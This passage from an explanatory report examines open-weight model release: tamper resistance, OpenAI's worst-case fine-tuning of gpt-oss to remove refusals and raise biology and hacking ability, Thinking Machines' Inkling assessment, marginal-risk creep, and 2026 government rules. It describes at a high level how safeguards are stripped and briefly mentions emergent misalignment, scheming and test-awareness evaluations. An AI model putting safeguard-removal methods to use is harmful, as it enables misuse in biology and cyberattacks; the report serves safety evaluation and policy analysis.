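More selective tamper resistance might allow harmless adaptation. TAR let a protected model learn economics, and PATCHER let one learn maths, but in neither case was the new training meant to change the model's values. Repairing a model's values and attacking them can both change what it refuses or prefers, and the difference is whether the new values are better. The developer would have to decide before release, for every later user, which changes would be improvements.

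### What partial resistance could still do

Tamper resistance may still be useful, because there is some evidence that the effort of altering a model affects how many people do it. In the 22 months before November 2025, producers published about 89 original altered models a month. Then a tool appeared that reduced the work to a single command, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338. The number of producers that 10a Labs had identified grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. If the tool caused this growth, making models harder to alter might deter some people.

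The tool may not explain the whole increase, since interest in altered models was already growing and developers kept releasing new models to alter. The number of applications using altered models began to grow faster in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs attributes the faster growth to software that made the models easier to download and run. Deterring producers matters less when one skilled person can supply everyone else.

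The case is stronger for protecting against accidents, which Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code or customer records usually wants to keep the model's other values, so the protection doesn't have to identify the trainer or survive repeated attacks.

Developers could also help such companies choose and test models. The large differences that Domingues and colleagues found suggest that some open models may be safer to adapt than others, though the ranking is uncertain because each combination was run only once. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this works reliably, a company might learn about a problem before paying for the training.

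It would still have to test the finished model, and on more than a few general questions. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on insecure code and asked them the eight questions that researchers commonly use, none of the answers counted as misaligned. But in their broader test, discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on their scale.

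## gpt-oss and Inkling: deciding on release by testing the model with its safeguards removed

A developer that expects other people to retrain its model can retrain a private copy first. It removes the copy's refusals, makes the copy as good as possible at dangerous tasks, and tests it to decide whether to publish the original. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Thinking Machines did a simpler version for its Inkling models in July 2026, and both companies published the weights.

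Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied a method they call malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, could collect training material on a dangerous subject and could spend at least a million dollars on computing. They also assumed the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's.

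OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. To make it better at biology, OpenAI trained it to look things up with a web browser and gave it specialist material, some of which a novice would probably have struggled to assemble. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 practice challenges, many from security competitions, and gave it a command line and a browser.

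OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" level for each kind of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, as their main comparison. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) without fine-tuning them.

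### Results in biology

The table combines the study's results with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile of the experts tested.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts | About equal to all three |
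| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below | Better than all three |

The released version scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. A developer that tested only that version would have missed the model's ability to outscore experts on those answers. But the fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training on that skill.

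The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Being no better than o3 is only partly reassuring, because o3 was already strong in biology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was the test of finding errors in published protocols, so that test seemed especially important in keeping a model below High.

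OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The halving had no visible effect, as the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all the relevant documents it could find. Wallace and colleagues did not test training the model on the documents OpenAI had removed, as an attacker might.

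### Results in hacking

The hacking training made little difference. On professional-level challenges that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training, the model's score rose by less than the margin of error, to three points below o3's. On five small simulated networks, no model completed any scenario without help.

The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser didn't help much either, because in 74% of attempts the model didn't try to use it. It failed mostly because it managed long tasks poorly, for example by misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

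An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. Suppose p is 0.1. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and about 13 are enough to reach 75%. If α is 0.5, it takes about 173. For the professional-level challenges, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker might accept that number when searching public code for flaws, but that it would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

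These figures are now out of date as a guide to what open models can do, as the tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro showed. In July 2026, Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* compared Inkling with five open models, none of which was among the three that OpenAI had used eleven months earlier.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training on finding errors in protocols and a new test using unpublished protocols.

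METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, but its review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

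METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability in biology. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. OpenAI described the decision as holistic, also taking account of likely attackers and available safeguards. Outsiders could therefore examine how OpenAI had attacked the model, but not how close the result had come to the High threshold.

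METR also points out a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish its own version. An attacker who lacked the money and expertise to do that retraining could then start from the company's version.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced the release of an open model with 975 billion parameters on 15 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was still testing a smaller model, Inkling-Small, and would publish its weights afterwards. The company published them on 30 July.

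Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision. The company's own tests covered weapons, hacking, other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts, some with images or sound, in 17 languages. It paired these prompts with similar but harmless ones to check that the models weren't refusing everything that looked suspicious.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when someone was testing it. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models, or safeguards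 meaningfully weaker than those models have.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models were still comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines published less evidence than OpenAI. It describes training its models to comply, but doesn't mention training them to get better at biology or hacking. That may matter less than it seems, because most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology model came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Thinking Machines also gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found Inkling's model card much shorter than those that US AI companies usually publish.

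Thinking Machines, by contrast, considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, even if it added no new ones. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if more people can run or adapt it. Inkling-Small performs about as well as Inkling with roughly a quarter of the parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). In November, the company released the much smaller Inkling 2 Mini, which has about 26 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) promotes it for use on people's own machines.

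### Is the model safe, and is everyone else ready?

Thinking Machines argues that developers should ask two questions before publishing weights. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning that organisations can fix their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use defensive tools that have kept up with the models.

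On this view, a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later, with no change to its weights, if defences improve. But defenders need capable models to prepare, and widening their access also gives more people the chance to misuse the models.

Staged release is meant to ease this problem. A company might first give selected defenders access through its own servers so they can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and write exploits without human guidance. A company using staged release could then let approved users fine-tune the model on its servers and approved safety researchers study the model's internals. Next, it could give the public monitored access, which would reveal how people try to misuse the model. The company keeps its infrastructure controls until it publishes the weights.

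Thinking Machines says each of these stages should widen access only when the evidence supports it, and that publication should not follow automatically. It also argues that fine-tuning on a provider's servers offers most of the benefits of open weights at lower risk. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows how the company applied the idea to its next model. On 5 November, the company offered the 594-billion-parameter model through Tinker and said it intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. A week may be enough to discover a serious problem, but it gives defenders little time to fix their systems. Announcing a date before the tests are finished could also make the release harder to postpone.

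In July, Thinking Machines had not decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would make it stop, but it promised a more detailed framework. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* favours stricter conditions for more capable models. *Beyond the Binary* would allow publication only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively reduce the risks, which is a more demanding standard than showing that a model is about as risky as existing open models.

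### How small increases add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, judging their models against those already available. Suppose that the most dangerous open model scores B₀ on some scale, and that developers treat an increase of d points as too small to matter. The next release can then score B₀ + d. But that release becomes the new baseline, so the one after it can score B₀ + 2d. After n releases that each use the full allowance, the baseline is

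Bₙ = B₀ + n·d

If d is 3, ten permitted releases add 30 points. If the baseline starts at 40 and serious danger begins at 60, the sixth release scores 58 and the seventh scores 61, even though the seventh developer can truthfully say its model added only three points.

This can happen even if nobody deliberately allows an increase. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several percentage points on some tests, so a model that is three points more capable may look no different from the baseline.

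The baseline can also rise while a developer is still testing. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available for comparison at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model in biology. This made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

A marginal standard therefore lets the least cautious developer raise the limit for everyone else. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, more careful companies can match that model and still report no added risk. Moonshot's rule for Kimi, which uses closed models as the baseline, allows even more risk.

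General ability has been rising quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, which came out about three months earlier. A standard that compares each model only with the latest ones could move quickly too, although the index doesn't measure danger.

Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem. They warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High capability or beyond without any single large jump, and they recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk. A developer could combine the two by publishing a model only if its dangerous ability is no greater than

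min(B + d, C)

where B is the current baseline and C is a fixed limit. The marginal test applies until B + d reaches C, and then the limit stops any further increase. OpenAI's High level is meant to work as an absolute limit of this kind. But a limit that a company keeps private gives outsiders no way to tell whether it has moved. Developers could also measure every release against the models available on one fixed date, so that ten increases of three points would count as 30.

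### Why a worst-case test gives only a lower bound

However hard a developer attacks its own model, someone may later find a better attack. If T is the set of attacks that the developer tries and F is the set that anyone will ever try, then

max over a in T of c(a(θ)) ≤ max over a in F of c(a(θ))

Here θ is the published weights, a(θ) is the model after attack a, and c is that model's dangerous ability. F includes everything in T, so apart from measurement error, the developer's result can't be higher than the true worst case. After publication, the weights stay the same while F grows.

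According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace described the gpt-oss study as an attempt to find a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. But in its model card, OpenAI describes the model's hacking scores as likely "lower bounds" on its ability. Both descriptions could be reasonable, because OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods, which probably went beyond what most attackers could do in 2025, but later attackers may have better methods.

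Wallace and colleagues suggest several improvements an attacker could make, including more varied training data and software that divides a task among several copies of the model. Their hacking model failed mostly because it handled long tasks poorly. Developers have since made large gains on such tasks, as K3.1 Pro's scores show, and someone could apply newer training methods to the gpt-oss weights.

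Retraining may also need less expertise in the future. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses Evo 2, an open biology model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data. Other researchers partly restored the missing abilities through fine-tuning. GovAI notes that such work has historically taken time and skill, but AI coding agents could take over some of it.

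The same uncertainty applies to closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio ran three of its gpt-oss tests on this newer closed model, including a version without refusals. But OpenAI can restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol if someone finds a better attack. An open model's test results therefore need to be further below the limit, which supports Tse and colleagues' proposal to set lower thresholds for open models.

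### The case for releasing anyway

Withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. Attackers can use the other model, and the public loses any benefits of the new one. Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it pointed out that people could already download models at least as strong as Inkling in dangerous subjects.

The argument works when the two models are equivalent. It is weaker when the new one is slightly more capable, cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and it can't justify the first release to reach a given level. It also depends on other developers' decisions being fixed, but a company that holds a model back may influence some of its competitors, though probably not all of them.

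Defenders also gain from open models. Thinking Machines points out that access to open weights let researchers learn how easily refusals can be removed. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a written policy. The team that won a US government competition in AI cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

Staged access could provide many of these benefits before publication, but only to defenders the company knows about and approves. Open weights also help defenders it would overlook and those who can't send sensitive data to its servers. Still, Thinking Machines accepts that the net effect on security is uncertain, because the same abilities could speed up attacks on unpatched systems.

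The case for defenders may be weaker in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days, while vaccines and treatments usually take much longer. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They call for more investment in society's resilience to biological and other threats, and for new ways to stop people from training models for particular harmful tasks. Their examples include TAR and Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models.

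## Government rules and the 2026 dispute over which weights may be published

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each decided for themselves whether their models were safe to publish. In July 2026, technology companies began to argue publicly about how far governments should control such decisions. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, set off the argument. It rattled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open weights.

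### The open letter

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter, which also appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

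The best argument made by supporters of open weights is that a few dominant closed models would concentrate power. Each would become a single point of failure, because attackers could breach it and it could go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. Customers would also depend on a few suppliers, whereas a company that runs open weights controls its own data and keeps the improvements it makes.

The signatories also expect open models to become safer because more people can examine them. The retests of TAR give this some support, since outsiders found its faults by attacking published models. But those models had only eight billion parameters, so the research didn't require anyone to publish a frontier model.

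The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They don't mention China, but if American developers stopped publishing weights, companies that wanted an open model would presumably turn to Chinese ones.

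### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He worries most that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. Banning open weights would not prevent this, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may pose a greater risk of such attacks than closed models, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he points out that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely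 to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from testing.

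Amodei's strongest argument concerns biological weapons. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. A developer that published such a model by mistake couldn't withdraw it while the defence was being prepared. He therefore rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wants to settle the question with tests before release.

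The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a general ban, and both would deal with unlawful distillation through targeted legal measures. They disagree about who benefits from wide access, and probably about whether compulsory testing is one of the "premature restrictions" that the signatories oppose.

A test that treats open and closed models alike could still affect them very differently. If a model has a dangerous ability, a closed developer could pass by showing that refusals, classifiers and monitoring keep people from using it. An open developer would have to show that the model's refusals survive tampering, which no published defence has reliably done. Above some level of ability, Amodei's test could therefore amount to a ban on open weights, although he mentions recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer.

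### Commercial interests

Many of the letter's signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and others host models or build products on them. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies selling closed models gain when governments scrutinise open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition.

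Amodei denies that this is his aim and says that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competitors. The limits on chips and distillation that he does support would also help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese rivals. However, commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed the letter. Google and OpenAI signed even though, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the day before the letter appeared that "having more models is a good thing".

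The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It recommends rules based on what a model can do and what governments can enforce, rather than on openness alone.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, a term that European Commission guidelines apply to models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the Act's duties. To qualify, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the developer must make no money from the model and publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use it.

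The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, for which the Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The chairs who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall into this category, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site about the Act.

A common rule of thumb estimates the training operations as

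C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so a model of that design would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Many small open models stay well below the threshold, but the largest ones can easily pass it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure, whether or not the weights are open. They can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other adequate means. Under the code, a company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

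The code also calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for companies to take account of how they release the model. A developer that follows the code therefore can't treat easily removed refusals as adequate protection for open weights. But companies write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code sets no standard attack or minimum number of training steps, so two developers could test the same defence, one with LoRA and one without, and reach opposite conclusions.

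Companies must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a safeguard has become much less effective. A published attack on a tamper-resistance method could trigger an early review. For an open model, the review could change the developer's next release, but not the copies people already have.

The rules for people who modify models are unlikely to cover many attackers. CADE reports that someone who significantly changes a model may take on its provider's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion the model was trained on, and abliteration involves no training.

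The code normally requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Protecting such a model has little benefit, because anyone can download a better one. But as with the marginal-risk standard, one careless release, even from outside the EU, can lower the security required of companies with less capable models.

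The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can impose fines, and it can also request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that put their models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

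### The United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to monitor their risks. It was responding to an order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked, and its assessment predates gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and Inkling.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed by Trump on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not authorise any licence requirement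 for publishing a model.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the voluntary framework that officials showed companies on 4 August does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and doesn't restrict open ones after release. Fung (2026) reported in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* that Chinese open-weight models are also outside the testing. During a review, a company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. A developer of open-weight models could do all of this before publication, while its infrastructure controls still work.

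The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests that a review would have little effect because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. That is a good reason not to rely on testing whether the model refuses harmful requests, but the government could test what the model can do once its refusals are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the exclusion. It argues that open and closed models differ so much in their lifecycles and security properties that putting both through the same review would create paperwork without equal protection. This reasoning supports having a separate test more than it supports having no test.

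Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they might extend the framework to open models. A Democratic member of Congress and policy experts at think tanks that usually favour light regulation have complained about the government's refusal to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the test itself might need to stay secret, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works.

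Congress and federal agencies have concentrated on Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported that in September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described the strategy as procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic rivals, rather than a general ban.

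### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open models. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use them. They found that the models are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. Their examples of such companies include DoorDash, which had signed the July letter.

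The chairs compare the situation to the one with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment small American phone carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin.

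The chairs also warn that anyone can spend a few thousand dollars on computing to strip the safeguards from the newest open model by Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI. Zhipu co-wrote the risk-management framework by Tse and colleagues. As an example of the danger, the chairs describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

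The report makes twelve recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models for federal contract work or in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

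These measures address dependence on China and the possibility of hidden behaviour in Chinese models. A bill of materials would help a company find out what it is running if its suppliers are honest. But the measures would do little about attacks like those in South Korea. Amodei's objection applies here too, since a rule for American contractors doesn't bind a criminal abroad. Judging a model by its country of origin also overlooks American open models, whose safeguards people can also remove.

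### China

Chinese policy has generally encouraged open releases. The House report describes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But on 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) describes the main exceptions in the draft, which covers running a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would qualify for simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

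A developer might need a licence to publish a new model that falls under the controls, but once the weights are public, the exemption would apply. Beijing would therefore have to decide whether to allow publication before the release. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. At least one major open release went ahead despite the draft, as Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after it appeared.

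### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Safeguards intact or removed? | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers that put models on the EU market, including foreign ones | Systemic risk, with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations | Safeguards count, but the code expects them to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Fines, information requests and recalls, which can't reach private copies |
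| US order and August framework | Closed developers that volunteer | A classified test of hacking ability | Not public | No restriction on open models; prosecutors can pursue criminal use |
| House chairs' proposals | Mainly federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Chinese origin | The bans depend on origin, not on a safeguard test | Users covered by the bans would have to stop using the model |
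| China's draft export controls | Exporters of 23 listed technologies | Export, including running a restricted model overseas | The published accounts describe no safeguard test | Public technology is exempt |

Only the EU rules clearly require developers to consider whether a safeguard will survive retraining, and they let developers choose which attacks to consider.

### What a national rule can achieve

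A government that stops its own developers from publishing a model delays public access only until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one. If t_home is the date when the domestic developer would have published and t_foreign is the date of the equivalent foreign release, the delay is

max(0, t_foreign − t_home)

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate how far open models trailed the best public closed models. He put K3.1 Pro, the best open model, about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about six months behind. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, it would have caused almost no delay in public access to an open model that capable, because a more capable Chinese one was already available.

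Blocking an American company from publishing its best closed model would have a different result. It might keep the public from getting equivalent weights for about three months, based on Raschka's estimate of the gap in general ability. The delay might be longer for hacking ability, where Barry put the gap at six to seven months shortly before K3.1 Pro came out.

The House chairs write that a six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly hacking. They rely on an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This finding compares only two models on one ability, and five months is close to six. The gap would also be shorter if it were measured from the date when comparable ability became generally available,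 because Mythos Preview was a closed model that most people couldn't use.

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use the time to prepare. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and distribute fixes, which could reduce the damage by the time an open model catches up. Three months would help much less against a biological threat if, as Amodei expects, preparing a defence takes years.

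Governments can also regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for access to their markets. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the prospect of fines gives a company with European customers a reason to comply. A developer with no European business has less reason to comply, and people in Europe could still download its weights from a site outside Europe. Pressure on a hosting company would remove only the best-known copies, as has happened with altered models.

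Amodei's proposed limits on chips and distillation would apply before the weights exist. He argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation lets it come within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, enforcing those limits would widen the American lead. But they would also slow the development of harmless models, and they would not affect weights that are already public.

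Compulsory testing would have to be worldwide to work, as Amodei acknowledges, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in preventing them. If the October draft becomes law, Beijing could use licensing to hold back a dangerous open release or to gain a commercial advantage. The House chairs note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.
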